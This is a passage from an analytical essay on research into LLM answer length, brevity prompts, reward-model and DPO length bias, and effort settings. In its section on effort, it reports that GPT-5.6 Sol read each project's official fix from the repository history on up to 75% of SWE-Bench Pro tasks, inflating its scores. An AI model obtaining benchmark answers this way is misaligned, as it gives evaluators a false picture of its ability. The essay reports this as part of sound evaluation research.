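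### Judges that prefer a long wrong answer

Chiang and Lee suspected that the models calculated needlessly because of the reward models used to train them. They had no access to the reward models behind ChatGPT or Llama, so they used ChatGPT and GPT-4 as substitutes. They collected about 100 correct and 100 incorrect ChatGPT answers that contained needless calculations, paired each with a short correct answer ("The answer is" followed by the number), and prompted both substitutes to pick the better of the two.

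When both answers were correct, both judges, ChatGPT and GPT-4, preferred the long one. When only the short answer was correct, ChatGPT still consistently preferred the long one, while GPT-4 chose the short one in 61% of cases and the long one in 34%.

The judges' instructions were to ignore length, but also to consider depth and level of detail, which a one-line answer lacks. This might justify preferring the longer of two correct answers, but it hardly justifies preferring a wrong answer to a right one. ChatGPT may have missed the errors because it had made them itself. GPT-4's 34% is stronger evidence, because GPT-4 had answered all of these questions correctly.

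The experiment shows that a judge can reward needless calculation, but it doesn't show that such judgments caused models to do it. Alpaca and Vicuna, which had not been through RLHF, also gave redundant answers about 40% of the time.

Some newer reward models have the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on GSM8K questions. They measured how often each model scored a correct answer above a wrong one, once with both answers averaging under 200 words and once with the correct answer padded to an average of 477. An older model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded, so it was rewarding length. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was padded.

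Fein and colleagues attribute this reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. A chat model trained with such a reward model might learn to be too brief. The 2024 judge experiment is therefore a poor guide to current reward models in general, though commercial developers keep most of theirs private.

### Asking large models to be brief

A 2026 experiment on brevity reported a much larger effect. It tested 31 models, ranging in size from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems. The problems came from GSM8K, from BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and from three multiple-choice sets: ARC-Easy, CommonsenseQA and MMLU-STEM. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), small models did better than large ones by more than five percentage points, with an average lead of 28.4 points.

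The author then gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models under three prompts. The control prompt contained little more than the problem. The brief prompt asked for a short answer, such as a solution in under 50 words. The direct prompt asked for the answer alone.

With the brief prompt, the large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while their typical answer shrank from 197 tokens to 78. The small models' lead fell from 44.2 points to 14.8. The large models overtook the small ones on GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, but the brief prompt did not narrow the gap on BoolQ.

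With the direct prompt, the large models scored 61.7%. The author concludes that some reasoning helps but that large models normally write too much, which introduces errors. Still, the direct prompt produced about four fifths of the gain with no visible reasoning.

If the author is right, large models could score at least 26 points higher on these problems if users asked for less elaboration. But a 26-point gain would raise average accuracy across all 1,485 problems by only two points, because these problems make up 7.7% of the total.

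### Problems chosen because large models failed

The study tested brevity only on problems where large models had done badly, so almost any change of prompt could have raised their scores. Suppose a model always fails 100 problems and has an even chance of solving another 100, depending on small differences in wording. With the first prompt it fails 150 problems, the 100 it always fails and 50 of the others. A researcher then retests only those 150 with a second prompt that is no better than the first. The model solves about 25 of them, so its accuracy rises from zero to 17%. It would also fail about 25 of the 50 problems it solved the first time, but the researcher never retests those.

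The real selection was less extreme, because it used group averages and the large models solved some of the 115 problems from the start, but it would bias the result in the same direction. The small models' results also fit this explanation. The author had chosen problems that these models did well on, and their accuracy fell by about three points under the brief prompt.

Selection may not explain all 26 points. Testing the brief prompt on all 1,485 problems, and counting the answers it made wrong as well as those it corrected, would have shown how much selection explains.

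### A brief prompt that also asked for a letter

The prompts differed in more than the length they asked for. On multiple-choice problems, the brief prompt asked for "just the letter and ONE sentence explanation". The printed control prompt gave only the question and the word "Answer:", without asking for a letter. A program searched for a phrase such as "the answer is B" or a lone letter in the final sentence, and counted anything else as wrong. It would have marked a correct answer such as "carbon dioxide" wrong if the model didn't name its letter.

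The results for the five sets fit this explanation better than they fit overthinking. The table shows the 95% interval for the improvement under the brief prompt and how many of the large models' failures the author classed as over-reasoning (verbose and incorrect logic) after reading a sample of 100.

| Problem set | Answer format that only the brief prompt requested | Improvement, in points | Failures classed as over-reasoning |
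|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | A letter | 43 to 63 | 43% |
| MMLU-STEM | A letter | 33 to 53 | 52% |
| CommonsenseQA | A letter | 24 to 44 | 41% |
| GSM8K | None | 11 to 31 | 76% |
| BoolQ | None | 2 to 14 | 82% |

Brevity helped least on BoolQ and GSM8K, where over-reasoning was the most common fault. If it worked by preventing over-reasoning, it should have helped most there. The largest improvements came on the three sets where the brief prompt also asked for a letter. On BoolQ, the control prompt had already told models to answer only "Yes" or "No". The over-reasoning percentages are rough, since they rest on only about 20 sampled failures per set, but the overall pattern is hard to reconcile with the author's explanation.

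Long answers could also be scored as incorrect without being wrong. The author stopped all output at 512 tokens, so a model that was still working at that point never reached its answer. Most answers were much shorter than this, but any that were cut off would have fit within the limit under the brief prompt. On GSM8K, one of the program's search patterns took the number after an equals sign, which in a long solution could be an intermediate result.

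The author checked 200 randomly chosen responses and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. But the 31 models gave about 46,000 responses to the full set of problems, so an error rate of 1.5% implies about 690 misread answers. The 11 models that the author counted as large gave 1,265 responses to the 115 selected problems and got about 640 of them wrong. Misreading almost certainly doesn't explain all of these failures, since the author found faulty reasoning in many of those he or she read, but in principle there are enough misread answers to do so. Choosing problems on which large models do surprisingly badly also tends to pick out the answers that the program misread.

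The study also defines a large model as one with at least 70 billion parameters, but two of the four large models it tested for brevity had 32 billion and 67 billion. Its table of models lists the 67-billion-parameter one, from DeepSeek, as a base model, which might ignore an instruction about length. The same table contains only four models above the threshold, not 11. However, the choice of models does not explain the main result, because Llama 3.1 405B, an ordinary chat model and the largest in the study, rose from 41.5% to 67.2%.

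The author acknowledges some of these limits. The seven models tested for brevity had a wider gap than the full group, so the reduction in the gap is an upper bound. The models also always chose the most probable next token, which may make large models wordier than they are in normal use. The author calls for replication.

The paper calls RLHF a "plausible origin" of the large models' verbosity, on the grounds that larger models are better able to act on people's preference for thoroughness, but it does not test this explanation.

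### How much the answer format can distort a score

When a program scores large models' answers, the error can be as large as the brevity experiment's whole effect. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 chat models to answer 15 sets of questions and end each response with "Final answer:" and the answer. They scored the responses with a program that searched for this phrase and compared the text after it with the correct answer, and also with a language model that judged the meaning. The language model's scores matched those of human annotators 97.5% of the time.

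| Model | Questions | Program's score minus judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Multiple choice | −23.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | Multiple choice | −3.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Multiple choice | +0.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | Multiple choice | −1.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Multiple choice | −23.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | Open maths | −30.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Open maths | −5.4 |

When the program scored multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 32B fell about 18 places in the ranking and Gemma 3 4B rose six. These scores could suggest that the small model knew more. On open maths problems, Llama 3 70B failed to end its answers as requested more than 60% of the time, which accounts for nearly all of its loss. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 32B almost always used the requested ending but then wrote something that did not match the expected answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that such mismatches often came from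 wordy answers.

Llama 3 8B lost far more than Llama 3 70B on multiple choice but far less on open maths, so format effects do not always favour small models. Any large collection of results will still include some problems where they do, and the brevity experiment used problems selected because small models did better on them.

Format errors are failures when another program has to read the answer, but a person reading a chat reply can use "The gas is carbon dioxide" just as well as "B".

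### Brevity on problems that nobody selected for failure

No one seems to have directly replicated the brevity experiment, but several other studies compare short and long answers. On ordinary problems, asking for brevity usually lowers accuracy slightly or makes no difference.

*Chain of Draft* (2025) tested two models on GSM8K with three prompts: one for the answer alone, one for full step-by-step reasoning, and one for reasoning in brief notes.

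| Model | Answer alone | Brief notes | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, accuracy | 53.3% | 91.1% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o, tokens | 1 | 44 | 205 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, accuracy | 64.6% | 91.4% | 95.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tokens | 1 | 40 | 190 |

Brief notes shortened the answers by about 80% and lowered accuracy by about four points. Leaving out the reasoning lowered accuracy by 31 to 42 points. Most of the text in the full answers was therefore nearly unnecessary, but on average it did not make them less accurate. These school problems need some working, so the result does not apply to questions that ask for a single fact.

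The extra tokens that reasoning training adds on simple arithmetic do not always raise accuracy. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on tasks such as adding or sorting lists of numbers. Phi-4 scored 78.9% with 379 tokens per answer, while Phi-4-reasoning scored 72.2% with 6,066. But the reasoning version of the smaller Phi-4-mini scored higher than the original, 70.2% against 54.6%. GPT-5 scored 97% at both medium and high effort. Prompting Phi-4-reasoning to be concise reduced its token use by 63% but also made it less accurate.

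JetBrains' *Does Speaking to Agents Like Cavemen Really Save 65% of Tokens?* (2026) describes a trial of an add-on that makes a coding agent, in this case Claude Sonnet 5, write in clipped, primitive English. Across 82 tasks, the agent scored higher with the add-on than without it on 8, lower on 10 and the same on 64, which is no detectable difference. The trial is a weak test of brevity, because the add-on leaves code and commands alone and total output fell by only 8.5%. The tasks were also hard, with an average score of about a third. In JetBrains' first run, on ten tasks, terseness seemed to lower the score, but the difference shrank in larger runs.

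### Whether extra words or extra steps do the damage

Long answers often contain more mistakes because models write more when a problem is hard for them. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, separated length from difficulty by comparing answers to the same question from the same model. They sampled many answers from each of 25 models on MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems, and paired shorter answers with ones that took the same approach but were at least one and a half times as long.

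The link between length and accuracy almost disappeared when answers were compared in pairs that shared a plan, although the unpaired answers of one small Qwen3 model had shown a correlation of −0.25. In the pairs, the longer answers were only 0.5 points less accurate across 13 independently trained reasoning models. Across five models without reasoning training, they were 0.4 points more accurate, which is well within the margin of error. A small harm remains possible, because the longer answers from those five models were 2.4 points less accurate when a different model decided which answers shared a plan.

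Wang and Reid also found that restating and elaborating were no more common in longer answers that won than in those that lost. Checking the result was more common in those that won, at least in the reasoning models. In a separate experiment with six models, they padded short reasoning with fluent text that contributed nothing to the solution, and accuracy changed by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. Padding alone thus seems to do little harm, even when it comes before the answer.

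This is consistent with the results on GSM8K-Zero. Wang and Reid compared only answers that followed the same plan, whereas the Llama models failed by using a plan the question did not require. Llama-2-13b-chat's error was to calculate John's income at all, and a shorter version of the same arithmetic would have been just as wrong.

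## Whether complex prompts bring out more ability

Claim 3, that complex prompts bring out more of a model's ability, is about how close a model comes to its own best. It can therefore be true even though chat models usually score lower on hard tasks than on easy ones. As an invented example, suppose a model scores 90% on a set of easy tasks and could reach 98% with a better prompt. On a set of hard tasks it scores 40%, and no tested prompt gets it above 42%. The elicitation gap is 8 points on the easy tasks and 2 on the hard ones, so the model comes closer to its best on the hard tasks even though it fails most of them.

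Chance can also create an apparent gap between equally good prompts. Suppose a researcher tests ten such prompts on 100 tasks, and the model has a 40% chance of solving each task. The luckiest prompt will typically score 47% or 48%. If the chance is 90% instead, luck adds only four or five points. A researcher who ignored this effect would therefore find a bigger gap on the harder tasks. To avoid this, the researcher can pick the best prompt on one set of tasks and measure its score on another.

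No study seems to have measured the gap this way at several levels of complexity. Existing studies cover parts of the question: whether models work harder on harder tasks, whether more elaborate wording helps when the information stays the same, and how models perform with more context or more instructions. Detailed prompts raise scores when they add information about the task, but that doesn't show that a short prompt leaves ability unused.

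### Effort on harder tasks

If models put much effort only into hard tasks, that could explain why they seem to do their best work on complex requests. Researchers usually measure effort by the number of tokens a model writes, including its hidden reasoning.

*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared token use on 200 problems in maths, coding and science. Across nine settings of OpenAI's reasoning models, token use generally rose as the share of correct answers fell. Google's Gemini 3 Pro instead wrote about 20,000 tokens per problem at almost every level of difficulty, then jumped towards its output limit on the hardest few. Some model families therefore match token use to difficulty more closely than others.

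OckBench provides little evidence about simple prompts because the researchers dropped every problem that their models solved more than 90% of the time on average. They also dropped those solved less than 10% of the time, then kept the problems on which token use varied most between models.

Other tests with a wider range of difficulty found the same general trend. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, average token use rose roughly exponentially with a statistical measure of each question's difficulty. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) controlled difficulty more directly. It used 40 questions that repeat an operation, such as updating a matrix, each in 30 versions with 1 to 30 repetitions. In nine of ten models, the rank correlation between the number of repetitions and average reasoning length was above 0.96.

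A rank correlation measures only whether token counts rise with difficulty. A model that wrote 1,000 tokens for one repetition and 1,100 for thirty would have a perfect correlation, although the second task has thirty times as many steps. So these results show that models write more on harder problems, but not that the increase is proportional to the number of steps.

Reasoning models sometimes reason less on the hardest problems. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested them on puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time. As the puzzles grew, the models reasoned for longer until they neared the size at which their accuracy fell to zero. Then they began to reason less, though they had not run out of tokens. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ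 − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. Some failures on large puzzles may therefore come from having to write out so many moves.

Those models are old, but some newer ones show a similar decline. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorted maths problems into four levels by how solvable they are. From the easiest level to the hardest, the average length of failed attempts fell from 101,700 tokens to 73,900 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 31,300 to 19,900 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The simplest explanation, according to the paper, is that the models abandon lines of reasoning sooner when a problem is very hard. Kimi K2.6 showed no such decline across all its attempts. If a model gives up early on problems it could have solved, it may leave the most ability unused on the hardest tasks, which is the opposite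 of claim 3.

### Whether more effort means more ability

More tokens don't always mean better work. In Du and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84.5% with an average of 28,600 tokens, while the later Claude Opus 4.7 scored 83.0% with 7,500.

Long reasoning can also be a sign of failure. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed attempts by people and six open reasoning models at the same problems. On a set of visual puzzles, the models wrote somewhat more on puzzles that took people longer, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. But among attempts at the same puzzle, the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones, while people spent longer on the attempts that succeeded. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so this compares different models. On one of the two other kinds of problem, whether the models' failed attempts were longer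 or shorter depended on how Wang fitted the data. The result is still a reason to be careful with OckBench, which measures difficulty by how often models fail. If failed attempts are longer, token use will rise as the pass rate falls, even if the models don't distinguish hard problems from easy ones.

A better test of effort keeps the task fixed and changes the model's effort setting. The table gives GPT-5.5's results on OckBench at the medium and highest settings.

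| | Coding | Science | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Accuracy, medium effort | 96.7% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy, highest effort | 100% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| Mean tokens, medium effort | 1,739 | 4,043 | 6,723 |
| Mean tokens, highest effort | 4,501 | 11,962 | 19,115 |

At the higher setting, the model used 2.6 to 3.0 times as many tokens in all three subjects and solved two more coding problems, one more science problem and five more maths problems. These differences are too small to show whether effort helps more where the model starts out weaker. The gains came from an effort setting rather than a prompt, so they are not strictly elicitation gaps, but they suggest how much a model might gain if a prompt made it work harder.

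Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight recent models at several effort settings and concluded that effort works like a fixed multiplier. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on such software tasks rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because it took 28 steps instead of 15. High effort seems to add work on easy tasks too, not only on hard ones.

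This is compatible with the finding that models write more on harder problems, since multiplying every task's tokens by the same number leaves the ratios between tasks unchanged. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models on arithmetic and found that they used more tokens on harder calculations. At low, medium and high effort, the larger model wrote significantly more when a sum written in digits required carrying.

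Higher effort often raised the total number of tasks solved, but not always. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol from its second-highest effort setting to its highest on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before. That may be luck, because each model tried each task only once per setting. In separate repeated runs, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance.

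Some of the gain from higher effort came from finding existing answers, which has little to do with programming skill. The software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro originally included each project's history, which could contain the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at the highest setting tested. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at the highest setting fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

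The models could not reliably judge from a task's description how much effort it needed, so a complex description is unlikely to make them apply the right amount. Starting at the lowest effort setting and raising it only when a check showed that the attempt had failed did at least as well as always using the highest setting.

The benefit of extra reasoning also depends on how hard the problem is. *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy on easy problems rises quickly with the first tokens and soon levels off, while hard problems need many tokens before accuracy improves much. A model that reasons briefly may therefore come close to its best on easy problems but fall further short of it on hard ones.

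### More elaborate wording

A prompt can look complex because of its wording alone. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "I should be grateful if you would identify the city that serves as Australia's seat of government" ask for the same fact. If sophisticated wording brought out more ability, models would give better answers to requests phrased like the second than to the same requests phrased like the first.

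*Disentangling Writing-Style Bias in LLMs*, an anonymous and undated draft, tests this on four smaller models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. A language model rewrote each question at four levels of reading difficulty, from simple to highly formal, and a second model checked that the facts and the question had not changed. The researchers then added typing errors to up to 20% of eligible words and, separately, replaced words with ones commonly confused with them, such as "affect" for "effect".

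The test questions were 100 maths problems from GSM8K, 100 science questions from ARC-Challenge and 150 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages. The formality of the wording changed accuracy by at most about three percentage points. On average, accuracy fell slightly as the wording became more formal on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, and showed no clear trend on HotpotQA.

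The models usually did best with wording between the simplest and the most formal. On GSM8K, three of the four did best with casual wording, one level above the simplest. On ARC-Challenge, all four did best with educated but not highly formal wording. The researchers suggest that the simplest versions leave too much unspecified and the most formal ones add clutter. The first explanation is somewhat at odds with their own check, which was meant to ensure that every version contained the same information.

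These results limit how much formality can matter on short questions, but they don't show that it never matters. The models already solved almost all of the GSM8K problems, so they had little room to improve. HotpotQA left more room, and formality made no consistent difference there either. The researchers could use only the 13% to 18% of questions that had clean rewrites at all four levels, and wording may matter least on questions that are easy to reword.

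The same draft tested requests for advice about graduate schools. Answers to the most formal prompts were about 24 words longer than answers to the simplest ones, but named 1.3 fewer schools. A language model that saw only the answers also rated those to the most formal prompts 0.43 points less specific on a five-point scale. Typing errors in the prompts made the answers warmer in tone and up to 27 words shorter, but didn't change the number of schools or the specificity.

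If the result for formality is right, formal wording produces longer answers with less substance. But that result depends on a statistical adjustment for prompt length. The most formal prompts averaged 162 words, compared with about 115 for the others. Without the adjustment, answers to formal prompts named slightly more schools rather than fewer, and the drop in specificity was only about a quarter as large. Only the most formal prompts were much longer, so the effect of their length is hard to separate from that of their style. The result also differed between models. With the adjustment, GPT-5.4 mini named about as many schools whatever the wording.

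Errors can do more damage when they affect the words that determine the answer. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) added mistakes typical of language learners to sentences from WinoBias, in which a model must work out which person a pronoun refers to. At an error level of 30%, mixed errors lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on sentences that fit gender stereotypes and by 9.8 points on those that went against them, averaged over five models. Preposition errors alone lowered accuracy by 12.4 points on sentences that went against stereotypes. A maths problem may still be clear with a misspelled word, but a wrong preposition can remove the clue that identifies the person. Correcting such an error improves the answer by restoring information, so the improvement is not evidence that polished writing brings out more of a model's ability.

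A prompt's tone can also affect performance, even though it adds nothing to the task. In *Mind Your Tone* (2026), ChatGPT-4o scored 81.3% with neutral prompts and 79.3% with threatening ones, the largest difference for that model. Another model lost 10.4 points when the prompt was sycophantic and 6.7 when it was threatening. Wording alone therefore creates an elicitation gap in some models, but a user would close it by leaving words out, because plain, neutral prompts did better than these more elaborate ones.

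Encouragement may be an exception. In the case described earlier, OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol not to give up, which may have helped by keeping the model from stopping early on an extremely hard problem.

### Answers that match the style of the prompt

Some users believe that a chat model matches the sophistication of the person writing to it, so that an expert-sounding prompt gets expert work. There is some evidence that models adjust their style to the prompt. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compared prompts that differed in linguistic features associated with women's or men's writing. The prompts requested emails, job applications and resignation letters. Models wrote plainer and more readable text for prompts with features associated with women, especially for emails and job applications, and more formal text in all three categories for prompts with features associated with men.

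The adjustment was incomplete, since politeness seemed to depend on the kind of document requested rather than on how the user phrased the request. It is also unclear whether the models were copying the prompt's style or inferring what sort of person wrote it. In either case, a more formal email is not necessarily better. Someone who asks a tax question in plain language may be best served by a plain answer, even if the model could write a technical one.

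In records of real conversations, style matching can look like a gain in quality. Suppose experts and novices send a model the same number of prompts. Experts use technical wording in 80% of their prompts and novices in 20%. Experts get a useful answer 80% of the time and novices 50%, regardless of wording, because experts know what to ask for and which facts to supply.

Experts then write 80% of the technical prompts, so these succeed 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50%, or 74%, of the time. Plain prompts succeed 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50%, or 56%, of the time. Technical wording appears to raise success by 18 points, but it has no effect, and a novice who copied the experts' vocabulary would still succeed half the time.

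A correlation between sophisticated prompts and sophisticated answers has the same problem, because people use technical language for technical subjects. A good answer about protein folding will contain more difficult words than a good answer about boiling an egg. To measure the effect of wording, researchers have to send the same request in different words. In the draft on writing style, which used this method, more formal requests did not get more accurate answers.

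### More context and more instructions

Adding context might be expected to narrow down what a model writes, and so make it commit to the answer the user wants. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, tested part of this idea with a measure of variety called the branching factor. For an output of N tokens with total entropy H, which measures how uncertain the model's choices are, the branching factor is

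B = exp(H/N)

A value of 2 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain at each step as it would be between two equally likely tokens.

The researchers expanded the prompts by adding worked examples before an exam question, text from a news article or story, or words the model was forbidden to use. Longer news extracts generally reduced variety. Longer lists of forbidden words increased it, perhaps because the models have trouble with negative instructions. No consistent pattern held across all tasks and models.

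The main tests used Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are old models. The branching factor also doesn't measure quality, since a model can be almost certain of a wrong answer and a good story may need variety. The result therefore doesn't refute claim 3, but it does count against the idea that a detailed prompt reliably makes a model settle on one course.

Putting several tasks in one prompt can make a model neglect some of them. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 maths questions, with a single limit on total reasoning tokens. The models could see how many points each question was worth and could answer in any order. The researchers counted a question as attempted if a model wrote at least 200 tokens on it or came back to it.

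| Questions in the exam | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions attempted | 76% | 57% | 36% |
| Correlation of tokens with difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Correlation of tokens with position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Correlation of tokens with points | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |

As the exams got longer, the models based their effort less on how hard a question was and more on how early it came. Telling them to plan made them spread their tokens more evenly, but did not make them favour the questions worth more points. Fan and colleagues think the models keep going once they have started a difficult question. A user who sends a long list of tasks may therefore get careful work on the first few and little on the last, at least when the model has limited room to reason. The same model might have solved the last task if the user had sent it alone.

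Even two questions can interfere with each other when combined. Zhang, Sun and colleagues combined pairs of unrelated maths questions and compared the length of each model's reasoning with its total length when the two questions were asked separately. The difference averaged between 32% and 53% of that total, depending on the model. Some of this is random variation, since they sampled only eight answers per question.

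They also give an example in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 300 more tokens on a question about squaring than on one that required adding and then squaring, and its accuracy was 12.5 points lower on the simpler question. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but if the researchers took eight samples here too, the difference in accuracy is a single wrong answer.

Training a model to divide its reasoning more consistently may improve its work. The researchers trained four small models on correct solutions, selected so that the reasoning for a combined question was about as long as the reasoning for its two parts together. The average score of an 8-billion-parameter model on six maths and science tests rose from 54.5% to 59.5%. Training on randomly chosen correct solutions instead raised it to 57.5%, so the more consistent lengths seem to have added about two points. Poor allocation of effort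 therefore probably leaves some ability unused on both simple and combined questions.

Whether a long list of requirements gets more out of a model also depends on how the answers are scored. In the tests by Yang, Shi and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4o met 85% of the requirements in prompts that stated 19. That is about 16 stated requirements met, compared with at most one for a prompt that states only one, so by this count the longer prompt got more out of the model. But if each requirement had an independent 85% chance of being met, GPT-4o would meet all 19 in only about 5% of its answers (0.85¹⁹). Meeting 16 out of 19 may be a good result for a travel plan, but if a program fails unless every condition holds, the user might do better to state the requirements a few at a time and check the result after each step.

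## Whether preference training is the cause

Claim 4 is that preference training causes both the padding on simple prompts and the better work on complex ones. Comparing finished chat models can't test this, because they differ in their base models, example answers, preference data and reasoning training all at once. For example, *Ministral 3* notes that Ministral 3 and Qwen 3 differ in verbosity. It says the likely reason is that Qwen 3 had a stage of reasoning training before its general reinforcement learning, but the comparison can't confirm this.

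Finished models also give answers of such different lengths that preference training alone is unlikely to determine length. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, collected at least 30 answers to each of 279 open-ended prompts from 18 models. Two answers to the same prompt differed in length by an average of 486 characters when they came from the same model and 1,511 when they came from different models. Between 2024 and 2026, the difference in length between models from five families grew by about a third. If preference training pushed every model towards one thorough style, the lengths should have moved closer together.

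Some developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training, so any systematic difference between two consecutive copies must come from the stage between them. The difference could still be due to the training method, the data used in that stage, or both.

### What DPO does to length

Most of the published before-and-after measurements concern DPO. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) applied DPO with the UltraFeedback preference data to Tulu 2 13B, which had been through SFT only, and to Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already put through SFT, RLHF and DPO. They measured response length on AlpacaEval 2, a set of varied instructions. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports lengths on ArenaHard, a set of harder user requests. Singhal and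 colleagues also tried DPO on the three datasets they had used for reinforcement learning.

| Source | Model before DPO | Tokens before | Tokens after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | SFT model, RLCD | 59 | 68 | +15% |
| Singhal and colleagues | SFT model, Stack | 203 | 248 | +22% |
| Singhal and colleagues | SFT model, WebGPT | 100 | 164 | +64% |
| Lu and colleagues | Tulu 2 13B, SFT only | 262 | 372 | +42% |
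| Lu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 421 | 422 | 0% |
| *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* | SFT model | 1,254 | 921 | −27% |
| *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* | Instruct model | 580 | 533 | −8% |

The Tulu 2 result is good evidence that preference training can lengthen answers, because the two versions differ only in the DPO stage. The DPO version that Tulu's own developers released averaged 382 tokens, so two teams got nearly the same increase. Accuracy rose too, with the average score on five benchmarks, including school maths and general knowledge, going from 49.7 to 52.8.

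Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers stayed the same length, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the model's thorough earlier training. Perhaps Meta's own preference training had already made its answers as long as such data would make them. Meta did not release the model's intermediate versions, so nobody outside the company can check.

Another study got a different result for models of this kind. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that DPO lengthened answers by 10% to 40%, both in models that had only been through SFT and in models that their publishers had already trained on preferences, including Llama 3 8B Instruct. The effect on the same starting model may therefore depend on the preference data or settings.

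In the bottom rows of the table, DPO instead shortened the SFT model's answers by a quarter, while the model's win rate against an early GPT-4 rose from 10% to 39%. The SFT model averaged 1,254 tokens and rarely won, so its answers may have been rambling, in which case judges would prefer shorter ones. ArenaHard's requests are harder than AlpacaEval's, but the two studies used different models, so the results don't establish that DPO shortens answers to hard requests and lengthens answers to ordinary ones.

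The effect on length also depends on the algorithm. In the same study, twelve methods of preference training on that SFT model produced average answer lengths from 516 to 1,588 tokens, and only two made the answers longer.

### A length effect inside DPO

Even with unbiased judges, DPO might treat long and short answers differently. Its formula implies a reward for each answer:

reward(y) = β × Σ log(π(token) / π_SFT(token))

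The sum has one term for each token in the answer. A term is positive if training has made that token more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. DPO trains the model to widen the gap between the preferred answer's reward and the rejected one's.

As an invented example, suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised every token's term to 0.05. A 300-token answer then has a reward of 1.5, and a 100-token answer has a reward of 0.5. If the long answer is preferred, the gap is 1, which looks like progress even though the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. If the short answer is preferred, the gap is −1.

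Lu and colleagues argue that pairs with a long preferred answer have too much influence on training. The DPO formula alone does not establish this. DPO gives a pair less weight as the preferred answer's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected answer's. The weight is 0.27 when the preferred answer's reward is higher by 1, and 0.73 when it is lower by 1. However, a longer preferred answer also adds more terms to each update.

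Their experiment is more persuasive. They took two subsets of UltraFeedback, each with about 27,000 pairs. The preferred answer was always the longer one in the first subset and always the shorter one in the second. Tulu 2 averaged 49.7 on the five benchmarks after SFT, 51.0 after DPO on the first subset, and 40.6 after DPO on the second. Its score for following explicit instructions also fell from 37 to 6 after DPO on the second subset.

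They then changed the formula to draw equal numbers of tokens from both answers, and called the new version SamPO. In the example above, both rewards would be 0.5 and the gap would be zero. With SamPO, the second subset gave an average of 49.7, so the damage to the model had not come from the short preferred answers themselves. A developer who wants brevity can't always get it by training on short preferred answers with ordinary DPO.

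The flaw in the formula explains only part of the added length. On the full dataset, SamPO reduced Tulu 2's average response from 372 tokens to 339, which is still 77 more than the SFT version's average. The remaining 70% or so of the increase most likely came from the preference data.

### Olmo 3 after each stage

Olmo 3, a more recent model family from the Allen Institute for AI, has public copies saved after SFT, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning. It includes a reasoning version, Think, and a version for everyday chat, Instruct. *Olmo 3* (2025) notes that preference data often promotes overly verbose answers, so the developers reduced the length bias in Instruct's preference data before running DPO. This lowered benchmark scores immediately after DPO but produced a better model after reinforcement learning.

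Olmo's preference data also differs from the kind the hypothesis is about. Many pairs consist of an answer from a strong model, which is assumed to be better, and one from a much weaker model. For Think, the two were Qwen3 models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The Instruct data also included multi-turn conversations and pairs chosen by a GPT judge.

The developers report accuracy after each training stage, which gives some evidence on whether preference training helps more with complex requests. The table shows the results for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model.

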